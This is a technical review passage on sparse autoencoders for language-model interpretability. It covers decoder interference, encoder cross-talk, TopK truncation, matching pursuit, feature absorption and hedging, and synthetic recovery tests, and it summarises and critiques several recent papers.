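where ρ is the overlap d_i · d_j, π is the co-activation frequency, and M is the average of z_i z_j on the tokens where both are active. If any factor is zero, so is the interference. *Archetypal SAE* had already multiplied code products by decoder overlaps in 2025, but kept only the pairs with negative overlap, whose contributions partly cancel.

Very different pairs can have the same score:

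| Pair | Overlap ρ | Co-activation frequency π | Average product M | Effective interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and weak | 0.2 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Rare and strong | 0.2 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.002 |
| Rare, with large overlap | 0.8 | 1 in 400 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Large overlap, never together | 0.8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Suppose the two latents in each pair have equal values whenever both are active. In the frequent, weak pair that value is 1, and projecting onto one latent's direction picks up an extra 0.2 from the other. In the rare, strong pair the value is 10 and the extra is 2, which could push a latent well over a fixed threshold. In the pair with large overlap, the projection gives 1.8 for a latent whose value is 1. Someone worried about false alarms on unusual inputs would care most about the rare pairs, which can't be identified from the average. Costa and Tolooshams therefore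 treat the three factors as a profile to be read alongside the score.

Adding up the scores shows how much of the reconstruction comes from cross terms. The average squared length of x̂, which the paper calls reconstruction energy, equals the latents' own terms plus the effective interference of every ordered pair. If the two latents from the earlier example, whose directions have an overlap of 0.6, both have a value of 1, their own terms add up to 2 and the cross terms to 1.2. Cross terms then make up 37.5% of the total energy of 3.2.

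Positive cross terms are called constructive because they lengthen the reconstruction, and negative ones destructive because they shorten it. Latent values are never negative, so the sign depends only on whether the two directions point partly the same way or partly opposite. Dividing the total of each kind by the energy gives a constructive share and a destructive share, which add up to the net share. Keeping the two shares separate matters because a net share near zero could mean either that co-active latents are almost perpendicular or that large positive and negative terms cancel.

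Neither word describes quality. In the example, constructive interference is 37.5% of the energy both for the exact code (1, 1) and for the code (1.6, 1.6), which overshoots. The squared error is

‖x̂‖² − 2 x · x̂ + ‖x‖²

and cross terms account for part of ‖x̂‖² without showing how well x̂ lines up with x.

### Four ways to balance cross-talk

Effective interference describes the decoder, and cross-talk is its counterpart in the encoder. Costa and Tolooshams derive an identity that any encoder must satisfy on its active latents.

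Let w_i be the encoder direction of latent i and c_i its encoder offset, or bias, and measure x from the decoder offset b. An active latent's value is z_i = w_i · x + c_i. The activation is the reconstruction plus the error r, so x = Σ_j z_j d_j + r. Substituting this and moving everything to one side gives

0 = (w_i · d_i − 1) z_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · d_j) z_j + c_i + w_i · r

The first term is zero if latent i responds to its own direction with exactly the right strength. The second is the cross-talk from other active latents. The remaining terms are the bias and residual coupling, which is the amount of reconstruction error that the encoder direction picks up. Cross-talk between two latents can differ by direction, since w_i · d_j need not equal w_j · d_i, but effective interference is symmetric.

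The identity follows from algebra, so it holds however good the autoencoder is. It becomes informative if we also assume that the active latents take the best possible values. The error is then orthogonal to every active decoder direction. If each encoder direction is also tied to its decoder direction, the residual coupling disappears, and something else has to balance the cross-talk.

When the encoder and decoder share unit-length directions and there is no bias, the dictionary cannot compensate for cross-talk, so the cross-talk has to be zero. Two latents with positive values must therefore be perpendicular. Costa and Tolooshams prove that a small training step on an activation where two such latents are both active reduces their squared overlap, unless they are already perpendicular or write identical components. The result does not apply to pairs that are never active together. If the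 network's own features overlap, the constraint replaces interference with basis failure. For example, two perpendicular latents can reconstruct everything in the plane of two features with an overlap of 0.6, but they cannot both point along those features.

Three other arrangements let the decoder keep its overlap. Each can correct the first latent's reading when both latents in the two-direction example are active at 1, but they do not all work when the first is active alone:

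| Encoder for the first latent | Reading with both active at 1 | Reading with the first alone at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain projection onto d₁ | 1.6 | 1 |
| Projection with a bias of −0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Projection scaled by 0.625 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Separate direction (1, −0.75) | 1 | 1 |

A bias can subtract the average cross-talk that a latent receives while it is active. The bias is the same for every token, so it over-corrects when the interfering latent is absent and under-corrects when that latent is unusually strong. A reading of 0.4 could easily fall below a threshold, and the correction for interference would then cause an encoder error.

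Changing the length of the encoder direction, called its gain, has a similar effect. Under the optimality assumption, the best gain is

1 / (1 + average cross-talk / average own value)

with both averages taken over tokens where the latent is active. Here that is 1/1.6 = 0.625. Positive cross-talk calls for a gain below 1, and negative cross-talk for a gain above 1. The correction again depends on which latents usually occur together.

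In an untied encoder, a latent's encoder direction can differ from its decoder direction. If the first latent's encoder direction is (1, −0.75), the second latent has no effect on the first one's score, although their decoder directions still overlap by 0.6. This works however strongly the two latents are active, but a larger dictionary has no such perfect solution, because the ideal encoder direction depends on which latents are active and each latent has only one encoder direction. An untied encoder should therefore suppress cross-talk mainly between latents that are often strongly active together.

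### Experiments on Pythia-160M

Costa and Tolooshams tested these predictions on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents, about 40 of them active per token, on the 768-dimensional residual stream after layer 8. They trained four types (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), each with tied weights, with tied weights plus a bias, a gain or both, and with untied weights. Each autoencoder trained on 200 million tokens, and another two million were held out for evaluation. The held-out text provides enough data to measure totals over all pairs of latents but little data for most individual pairs, since the average pair is active together on only about 12 tokens.

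In the tied autoencoders without a bias or gain, squared overlap summed over the whole dictionary rose during training, while squared effective interference rose to a peak and then fell. The fall fits the prediction that training separates only the latents that fire together. The rise in overlap is less surprising given that overlap had almost no room to fall. The decoders started from random directions, whose average squared cosine in 768 dimensions is about 0.00130, and the lowest possible average for 16,384 directions is about 0.00124.

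The feature pairs that co-activated most often and most strongly had overlaps close to zero or slightly negative in the tied version. Adding a bias or gain, or untying the encoder, shifted many of them towards positive overlap. In the untied autoencoders, each feature's encoder direction was nearly perpendicular to the decoder directions of the features it often co-activated with, as predicted. This removed most of the effect of the decoder overlap on the scores.

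The autoencoders' learned biases and gains were also close to the values calculated from average cross-talk. For biases, the average gap was 0.04 to 0.05 in the TopK and BatchTopK versions and 0.11 to 0.14 in the other two. In a tied autoencoder with a bias, however, the identity forces this gap to equal the residual coupling. A small gap therefore shows that the values are close to optimal for the active latents, but does not show that cross-talk caused training to produce those biases. The paper also says that its results do not single out one mechanism.

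Cross terms made up a large part of these autoencoders' reconstructions. In the untied versions, the constructive and destructive shares had a combined magnitude of about 40 to 50% of reconstruction energy, and the net share (constructive minus destructive) was about 15 to 25%. For example, if the combined magnitude were 45% and the net share 20%, the constructive share would be 32.5% and the destructive share 12.5%. In the tied versions, sizeable positive and negative terms mostly cancelled, especially with JumpReLU, so interference would have looked negligible from the net share alone.

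Reconstruction improved as interference increased. For TopK, FVU fell from 0.118 with tied weights to 0.086 with a bias and 0.083 with an untied encoder. This counts against treating effective interference as a defect to minimize, but it doesn't prove that the cross terms caused the improvement, since a less constrained encoder can reduce error in other ways.

The general pattern also appeared outside the main experiment. Autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits had the least effective interference when tied and more as the constraints were relaxed. Ready-made autoencoders from SAEBench, a public benchmark, generally had even more of it than the untied ones in the main experiment, both on the same layer of Pythia-160M and on Gemma 2 2B. These had been trained for longer and with different settings, so the 40 to 50% figure is specific to one training setup. Varying k and p produced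 no universal trend in net interference.

### Latents are not features

These totals were much more stable across training runs than the dictionaries they were computed from. When Costa and Tolooshams repeated the tied TopK training with different random seeds, the curves for overlap and effective interference stayed similar, but only 8.9% of latents matched a latent in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9. A strong interaction between two particular latents is therefore poor evidence about the model, because it may not appear in another dictionary trained on the same activations.

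Costa and Tolooshams acknowledge that the measure describes interactions among learned latents, not among the features the network represents. It can change when a latent splits into several or absorbs part of another, even if the model stays the same. In the two-direction example, the correct dictionary attributes 37.5% of the energy to interference. The merged latent along (2, 1) gives the same reconstruction with no interference because it is active alone, so basis failure can look like an improvement.

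Effective interference can also be zero when the model has lost information. For example, the three features 120 degrees apart cancel inside the network, before the autoencoder produces the code on which effective interference is measured.

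## What remains of interference when only the k strongest latents are kept

Many active latents in a code have small values, so keeping only the k strongest and setting the rest to zero removes weak activations and limits how many latents can interfere with one another. But the remaining latents can still overlap, and their values can include contributions from features whose own latents are now zero.

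### Training with TopK and cutting a code afterwards

Keeping the k strongest latents can mean either TopK training or truncation after training. In TopK training, only the k latents with the highest scores contribute to the reconstruction at each step, so the encoder and dictionary adapt to describing each activation with k latents. In truncation, a researcher takes a trained autoencoder, perhaps one with 100 active latents per token, and keeps only the ten strongest to make the code easier to read.

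If an autoencoder was trained with k = 40, truncating its codes to the ten strongest latents gives the same result as running its encoder with k = 10, because both use the same selection rule. The weights, however, were trained for 40 latents. *From Flat to Hierarchical* notes that autoencoders trained with a fixed k often perform worse when the sparsity changes after training.

Overlap can make truncation more harmful than the small values of the removed latents suggest. Suppose truncation removes 60 latents, each with a value of 0.1. The removed part of the reconstruction has a length of 0.77 if their directions are perpendicular, but 2.77 if every pair has an overlap of 0.2. Latents that look negligible individually can therefore add up to a large part of the activation.

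TopK training seems to remove many spurious firings. Gao and colleagues described latents by the short token patterns that activate them, and compared TopK with ReLU autoencoders of the same size and similar L0. The patterns accounted for a share of the TopK latents' activations more than 1.5 times as large as for the ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision. The share is probably smaller for ReLU latents because they also fire weakly on many unrelated tokens, which no simple pattern covers.

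However, a feature that is fully present can also get a weak score. In the earlier example, the shovel latent scored 0.4 instead of 1 because "yellow" pointed partly the opposite way, so a rule that removes weak scores will probably remove the shovel latent too.

There is also no obvious best k. Gao and colleagues found that token patterns described latents less well as k increased. But across 61 test tasks, a larger k made it easier to find a single latent that predicted a known property, such as sentiment or language. This improvement reversed at k = 512 on GPT-2 small, whose activations have only 768 dimensions.

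### How many pairs remain

A code with k active latents contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, or 780 at k = 40 and 8,128 at k = 128. TopK selects latents by score alone, regardless of the angles between their directions, so any of these pairs may overlap.

Even small overlaps matter when only 40 latents are active. If 40 equally strong latents had random directions in 768 dimensions, the other 39 would typically shift the projection onto any one of them by about 23%. The directions in trained dictionaries are not random, but the untied Pythia-160M autoencoders also had substantial interference at this sparsity.

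Costa and Tolooshams trained TopK autoencoders with different values of k and dictionary sizes. Average co-activation rose with k, as it must when every code contains more pairs of active latents. But on tokens where two latents were both active, the average product of their values fell. This makes sense because more latents share the same activation, and the latents added by a larger k have lower scores than those already selected. Average overlap between decoder directions also generally fell as k increased, except in the fully tied version.

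These changes can cancel because effective interference is overlap times co-activation frequency times average product. Going from k = 20 to k = 40 makes the average pair co-active about 4.1 times as often. If the average product fell to a quarter of its value, interference per pair would barely change. Costa and Tolooshams found no general trend in net interference as k increased. With k fixed, a larger dictionary spread co-activation over more pairs, while overlap and the average product changed less in most settings.

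The sweep used a single random seed, and the largest tied autoencoders reconstructed poorly. Net interference can also stay flat while large positive and negative terms both grow. The most important limitation for studying what selection removes is that each value of k had its own dictionary. The sweep therefore shows what happens when an autoencoder is trained at a different k, but provides little evidence about truncating an existing code.

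### Interference with no pairs left

At k = 1 there are no co-active pairs, so any measure built from pairs is zero. Interference can still be present, as it is with the two overlapping directions from before, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). When both features are active at strength 1, the activation is x = (1.6, 0.8) and both projections are 1.6. Breaking the tie in favour of the first latent gives the reconstruction 1.6d₁ = (1.6, 0). The error is (0, 0.8). Its squared length is 0.64, compared with 3.2 for the activation, so the relative squared error is 0.2.

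The surviving latent has a value of 1.6, although the first feature has a strength of 1. The other 0.6 comes from the second feature, whose latent is now zero. With k = 1, the part of the second feature along d₁ is added to the first latent's value, and the perpendicular part becomes reconstruction error.

| Code | Values | Co-active pairs | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw projections, both kept | 1.6 and 1.6 | 1 | 0.36 |
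| Raw projections, k = 1 | 1.6 and 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Exact code, both kept | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact code cut to k = 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Exact code cut to k = 1, then refitted | 1.6 and 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Dropping a latent from the raw code lowers the error from 0.36 to 0.20, even though it removes a feature that is present. A lower error after truncation is therefore weak evidence that the removed latents were spurious.

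The last two rows show a related problem. Cutting the exact code leaves the first latent at its correct value of 1. Refitting that value by least squares improves the reconstruction but raises the value to 1.6. In general, if S is the set of kept latents, R is the set of removed ones and x = Dz exactly, the refitted values are

z_S + (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹ D_SᵀD_R z_R

where D_S and D_R contain the corresponding columns of the dictionary. The second term is what the kept latents take over from the removed ones. It is zero only if those contributions cancel or the removed part is perpendicular to every kept direction. Refitting corrects interference among the latents that stay, but it can add interference from those that went.

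### When the strongest scores belong to the wrong features

Interference can also change which latents TopK selects. If a third feature has direction (0, 0, 1), perpendicular to the other two, and the three strengths are 1, 1 and 1.2, the projections are 1.6, 1.6 and 1.2. TopK with k = 2 then keeps the first two latents and drops the third, even though its feature is the strongest. This is an encoder error, because the three directions are linearly independent and a better encoder could recover all the strengths.

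Negative overlap has the opposite effect. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features of strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has a dimension to itself, while the other two point in opposite directions along one line. After a ReLU, their readings are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so k = 1 selects the weakest feature. A better encoder cannot fix this case because the information is lost in the model, whose activation contains only the difference between the two opposing features.

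Selection is much easier when only one feature is active. If the encoder uses the true feature directions, all of unit length, the active feature's latent has the highest score, because a unit direction overlaps with itself more than with any other. If its overlaps with the other directions are all zero or negative, ReLU alone sets the other latents to zero. Cui and colleagues prove that this encoder is optimal when features are so rare that almost every activation contains at most one.

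They also consider positive overlap, and state that TopK recovers a single active feature if

1 < k ≤ n − q

where n is the number of latents and q is the largest number of negative overlaps that any one feature has with the others. This range is too generous. With d₁ and d₂ there are no negative overlaps, so it permits k = 2. But if only the first feature is active, the scores are 1 and 0.6, and k = 2 keeps both. With k = 1, only the correct latent survives. More generally, if any other latent has a positive overlap with the active feature, keeping two or more latents lets at least one false activation through.

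Even the corrected condition is of limited use for language models, where autoencoders typically use dozens of latents per token. A k small enough to prevent false activations when only one feature is present will drop real features when many are present.

### Near-duplicate latents in TopK dictionaries

TopK ignores the angles between latents, so two latents with nearly the same direction can both score highly and take two of the k places. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) reports signs of this redundancy. In TopK autoencoders with 4,096 latents, trained on activations of the small language model Pythia 70M, the maximum coherence was 0.986 at k = 16 and 0.989 at k = 32. It reached 1.000 on the much larger Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents.

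The maximum coherence describes only the most similar pair of latents, out of about 8.4 million pairs in the Pythia dictionaries. In those dictionaries, coherence at the 90th percentile was much lower, around 0.33. If these figures are absolute cosines, as is usual, the pair with the maximum could also point in opposite directions, as some dense latents do. Near-duplicate latents also don't interfere if they are never active together.

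Chaudhry and colleagues left out the extra loss normally used to revive latents that have stopped firing, and 80 to 88% of the latents in their Llama dictionaries were inactive. Gao and colleagues used such a loss when they trained a 16-million-latent autoencoder on GPT-4, and only 7% of its latents were inactive. The redundancy may therefore be less severe in dictionaries trained with this loss.

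Chaudhry and colleagues proposed replacing TopK with two penalties, one on the latents' values and one on their squares. On Pythia 70M, their method reduced maximum coherence to between 0.94 and 0.96, but it raised coherence at the 90th percentile to between 0.63 and 0.69 and explained less of the variance. Whether this counts as less overlap depends on whether the maximum or the 90th percentile matters more.

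An unsuitable k can also distort the dictionary itself during training, which synthetic tests can show more clearly because the true features are known.

### Latents close to the cutoff

A latent just above the cutoff can disappear after a very small change in the activation. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with paraphrases in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They had GPT-4o reword short texts, checked that the meaning stayed the same, and measured sensitivity, the probability that a latent active on the original is still active on the paraphrase.

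They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 small with three dictionary sizes and three values of k, with three random seeds for each combination. They focused mainly on rare latents, which fire on about 0.5 to 5% of activations. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of these latents from 0.645 to 0.497, while dictionary size made little difference. Reconstruction improved over the same range, with mean squared error in the largest dictionary falling from 1.35 to 0.89.

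The scores just above and just below the cutoff were also closer together at larger k, differing by less than 0.01 in about 10% of texts at k = 32 and in 54% at k = 128. Selected latents close to the cutoff were much more likely to drop out of the selection on the paraphrase. When Huang and colleagues sorted the selected latents into eight groups by their distance from the cutoff, 94.1% of the nearest group dropped out, compared with 0.6% of the farthest.

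The 94.1% figure probably overstates how often an active latent disappears. The groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the study's 295 text pairs, so they seem to count every latent that TopK selected. Some of these latents had scores of zero or less, so the ReLU after selection had already set them to zero. Huang and colleagues note that such latents account for a substantial share of the apparent drops.

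The researchers also averaged the activations over each text's tokens before encoding them, although the autoencoders were trained on single-token activations. An average mixes features from many tokens at reduced strength, which probably puts even more latents close to the cutoff. On ordinary token activations, Gao and colleagues found that the k highest scores were almost always positive for reasonable values of k.

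The fall in sensitivity at larger k can occur without any particular latent becoming less reliable. A larger k counts weaker activations as active, and these are the easiest to lose. The strong activations that a smaller k would also select may be as stable as before. Some losses may also be correct, since a latent for a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase replaces that word.

Competition for places may not be the only cause, because Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a JumpReLU autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, where each latent has its own threshold. The drop rate was 61.8% for active latents nearest their thresholds and 1.5% for those farthest away. A small shift can therefore switch off a latent near any hard boundary. Cross-talk can cause such shifts, but a paraphrase also changes the activation itself, and the study does not separate the two effects. This sensitivity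 might also contribute to the loss of noun latents when adjectives come before the noun.

Forcing a wider gap at the cutoff roughly quadrupled the reconstruction error and lowered sensitivity. Huang and colleagues had more success with a training penalty that keeps a text's active latents ranked above their nearest rivals on its paraphrase. On texts they had not used to choose the method, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no change in reconstruction. In another check, the share of latents that stayed active on the correct paraphrase rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text rose by 5.5 points, so much of the gain may come from latents firing more readily. The method had little effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B and none on Gemma 2 9B.

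### Picking one latent at a time

Matching pursuit avoids some of these selection errors by updating the scores after each choice. It starts with the residual r equal to the activation, measured from the decoder offset, and repeats three steps:

1. Find the latent j whose direction has the largest inner product with r.
2. Add that inner product, dⱼ · r, to the latent's value.
3. Subtract (dⱼ · r)dⱼ from r.

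Once the method has picked a latent and subtracted its contribution, other latents with similar directions lose most of their score, because the subtraction also removes what they share with the first. A latent that has a cosine of 0.99 with the first and started with the same score keeps only 1% of that score.

In the three-feature example, matching pursuit picks the first latent and gives it a value of 1.6. The second latent's score then falls from 1.6 to 0.64 while the third's stays at 1.2, so matching pursuit picks the third latent next, where TopK chose the second. With two latents each, the relative squared error is 0.14 for matching pursuit and 0.56 for TopK with raw projections. Even after refitting, TopK's choice has an error of 0.31.

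But the value of the first latent is still 1.6 instead of 1, because the second feature is present but its latent was not kept. Better selection does not remove interference from features whose latents are not kept.

Each subtraction makes the residual perpendicular to the direction just picked, but not necessarily to earlier ones. With only d₁ and d₂ in the dictionary, two steps give values of 1.6 and 0.64 and a relative squared error of 0.07. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the selected values after each pick, so it would return exactly 1 and 1. *From Flat to Hierarchical* uses plain matching pursuit as the encoder of an autoencoder, and reports that the residual was often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier picks.

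This design also makes it safer to change k after training. Each step never increases the error, so stopping early gives a coarser reconstruction, but the values already chosen don't rely on later latents to cancel them. However, the encoder must pick latents one at a time, while a standard encoder computes all its scores at once.

### Testing whether interference persists

To find out how much interference selection removes, the dictionary has to stay fixed while k changes. Otherwise, a difference between k = 10 and k = 40 could come from the selection or from the different directions that each autoencoder learned. A sound test would take one trained dictionary and a set of held-out activations, keep the k highest-scoring latents for several values of k, and refit their values each time. Costa and Tolooshams give the least-squares formula for a fixed support S:

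z_S = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹ D_Sᵀx

Refitting matters because the original values suit a different number of active latents. Without it, the test would measure errors in the encoder's values along with interference. If the formula returns negative values, non-negative least squares is more appropriate.

The next step is to add up the positive and negative cross terms separately for each k and compare them with those from shuffled codes. Shuffling each latent's refitted values across tokens preserves how often and how strongly it fires, but breaks any tendency to fire with particular other latents. If the real codes have much larger cross terms than the shuffled ones even at small k, the strongest latents overlap with the latents they tend to fire with. If the difference disappears as k falls, most of the structured interference involved weaker latents.

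Shuffled codes no longer reconstruct their activations, so their reconstruction error is meaningless. It is better to divide the cross terms by the sum of the squared values than by total reconstruction energy, because shuffling doesn't change that sum. Shuffling also makes the number of active latents vary from token to token, which slightly raises the average number of pairs, from 780 to at most 800 at k = 40.

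Cross terms vanish at k = 1, so the test should also track the values of individual latents. In the two-feature example, the first latent's refitted value is 1 when both latents are present and 1.6 when it is alone. A large change like this shows that the shorter code has moved part of one latent's contribution into another. It doesn't show which value is closer to the model's own feature, because the longer code may also be missing latents or use the wrong directions.

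These changes are hard to interpret when two selected latents are near-duplicates. If their cosine is 0.99, refitting amplifies noise in their values about sevenfold, so the individual values can vary widely while their combined contribution hardly changes. Treating the pair as one latent, or reporting only its combined contribution, avoids mistaking an arbitrary split between the two for interference.

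## Synthetic tests in which the true features are known

Synthetic tests provide a list of the true features, which real language models lack. Researchers choose a set of feature directions, add a few of them together at random strengths to make each activation, and train an autoencoder on these activations. They can then compare each decoder direction with the true features, and each latent's values with the true strengths, to distinguish basis failure from encoder error. These comparisons also show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well with the wrong dictionary.

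### Absorption

A latent can regularly fail to activate on its own feature even when the reconstruction is perfect. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues demonstrated this in *A is for Absorption* (2024) with four perpendicular features. The first was present in 25% of activations and the others in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them exactly. They then let the second feature occur only with the first, just as the word "short" always comes with the property "starts with S". The first latent kept the right decoder direction but did not activate when the second feature was present, so it missed a fifth of its feature's occurrences. The second latent's decoder direction became the sum of the two features, so the reconstruction still included both.

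The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement, as it did the merged latent along (2, 1). When both features are present, the penalty is about 1.41 with one combined latent and 2 with two separate ones. A negative component along the second feature in the first latent's encoder direction is enough to keep that latent off. The two learned directions have a cosine of 0.71 although the features are perpendicular, but their effective interference is zero because the latents never fire together. A better encoder would not help, since using the combined latent also gives the lowest penalty for reconstructing that activation with this dictionary.

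Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, an open collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. At layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent fired on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the feature to the reconstruction. Setting it to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S in prompts that asked for the first letter. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. The reconstruction therefore contained the information, and the model used it, even though the main latent did not fire.

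### Hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each feature. When the dictionary is too small for that, a different distortion appears, in which a latent for one feature takes on part of another feature that has no latent of its own. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging.

Their simplest example has two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, and a single latent. Suppose that 30% of activations contain f₁ alone, 10% contain both, and the rest are zero. If the latent points exactly along f₁, it misses f₂ every time, and the average squared error is 0.1. If it turns slightly towards f₂, it reconstructs f₁ alone a little worse but the pair much better. The error is smallest, at about 0.07, when the latent points along f₁ + 0.3f₂, which matches neither feature.

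If the features are negatively correlated, the latent takes on a negative component of the missing one. If they are independent, the latent contains none of the missing feature, although the decoder offset b then absorbs that feature at its average strength. A stronger sparsity penalty can prevent hedging between weakly correlated features. It doesn't help when one feature occurs only with the other, because the mixed latent fires no more often than the correct one would.

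Absorption and hedging respond to dictionary size in opposite ways:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What rewards it | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Relation between the features | One occurs only with the other | Any correlation |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |
| Encoder and decoder directions | Change differently | Change alike |

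Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continuing training, alongside copies without the extra latents. If the old latents contained parts of features that now had their own latents, training should remove those parts. The old decoder directions changed more along the new ones than along random directions. The effect shrank as dictionaries grew from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero. However, random directions are a lenient comparison because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. The new latents and the changes to the old ones may both concentrate in those high-variance directions even without hedging.

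### When the correct dictionary reconstructs worse

Allowing too few active latents has much the same effect as having too few latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built activations from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, it learned mixtures of correlated features, and its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary at the same L0. Researchers usually choose between dictionaries by comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity, which in this case would lead them to discard the correct one.

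If two perpendicular features usually occur together and the code can use only one latent, the correct dictionary has to leave one of them out, while a merged latent captures both. In a test with five features and a true L0 of 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an autoencoder at the correct dictionary and set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that dictionary, and four of the latents took on part of a feature correlated with their own. They also prove that below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error.

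The features were perpendicular in all of these tests, so interference inside the model can't have caused the failures. Co-activation was enough to produce the wrong directions.

An L0 that is too high also does damage, but less. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct. An autoencoder whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training ended with the correct features, while one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 never fully recovered. The average absolute cosine between decoder directions was lowest at the true L0, which suggests a way to choose L0 when the features are unknown. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way also gave the best sparse probing results, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0. However, the method assumes that correct directions overlap less than mixtures do, which may not hold if a model stores related features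 in overlapping clusters, as Prieto and colleagues found in their networks trained on word lists.

### High explained variance with few true features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) made the features overlap by packing 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions. Each feature was active independently, with 20 active on average, and the autoencoders had the correct dictionary size and L0. Explained variance (1 minus FVU) was about 0.67 for BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent in the BatchTopK dictionary with a cosine above 0.8. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features.

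Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on how many latents can be active for each activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The limit matched the true number of active features only on average, because that number typically varied by four or five either side of 20.

It may be that no method could recover the exact codes in this test. In the simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, recovery began at about 2k log(N/k) dimensions. For this test that is about 200, twice as many as it had, so some activations were probably ambiguous even with the true dictionary. But that doesn't explain the wrong directions, since TopK found the right ones from the same kind of data.

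Real features differ greatly in how often they occur. When Korznikov and colleagues gave features firing rates ranging from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Rare features add so little to the average error that training puts almost no pressure on the autoencoder to learn them.

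Korznikov and colleagues also used real activations to compare fully trained autoencoders with partly random ones. One version had fixed random decoder directions, and another had fixed random encoder directions. In a third, soft-frozen version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best latent predicts a concept. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without altering others.

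| Version | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained one, on an automated test of how well short descriptions predict when a latent fires.

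A random decoder does almost as well as a trained one at probing, so a good probing score is weak evidence that a latent matches a feature. With 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The evidence against the editing and description scores comes mainly from the soft-frozen version, which is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, and the "short" latent carried "starts with S" at a cosine of only 0.12. Trained autoencoders also explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across layers and models. The experiment shows that good scores don't prove that a dictionary's latents match features, but it doesn't show how many trained latents do.

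### A limit on co-occurrence

Correlated features caused the failures in the tests with perpendicular features, and Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, derive a limit on how often features may occur together. For every pair of features, they take the share of one feature's occurrences in which the other is also present. Their recovery guarantee requires the largest of these shares to be well below

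1/√n

where n is the number of features. It also requires that features are nearly perpendicular, that only a few are active at once, and that each occurs often and strongly enough. The proof covers a simplified version of their own training method, which adjusts each latent's offset so that the latent fires at a chosen rate.

They tested the limit with n = 256 features in 48 dimensions, with three features active at a time. The threshold, 1/√n, is then 1/16, or about 0.06, and the share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached it. However, they tested only one value of n, so the result can't show that the threshold scales as 1/√n.

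The limit does not hold for every autoencoder either. In the test with 50 perpendicular features, the most common feature was present in about a third of activations. It was almost certainly present in more than 1/√50, or about 0.14, of the activations that contained some other feature, yet BatchTopK recovered every feature at the right L0.

Language models probably exceed this limit by a wide margin, so the guarantee probably doesn't apply to them. With a million features, the limit would be 0.001, and any feature active on more than 0.1% of tokens would exceed it even if that feature were unrelated to all the others. Related pairs such as "Christmas" and "December" would exceed it by far more.

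### Swapping the encoder and the dictionary

A wrong code can come from the dictionary or the encoder, and replacing one part at a time can show which is responsible. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did this with synthetic activations that had more features than dimensions. They compared four ways of computing a code:

- the autoencoder's own encoder and dictionary
- the autoencoder's dictionary, with a search for the best code for each activation
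- the true dictionary, with the same search
- a dictionary learned without an encoder, by alternating between that search and updates to the directions

If the search succeeds with the true dictionary, the activations contain the information. If it also succeeds with the autoencoder's dictionary, the problem is in the encoder. If it succeeds only with the true dictionary, the problem is basis failure.

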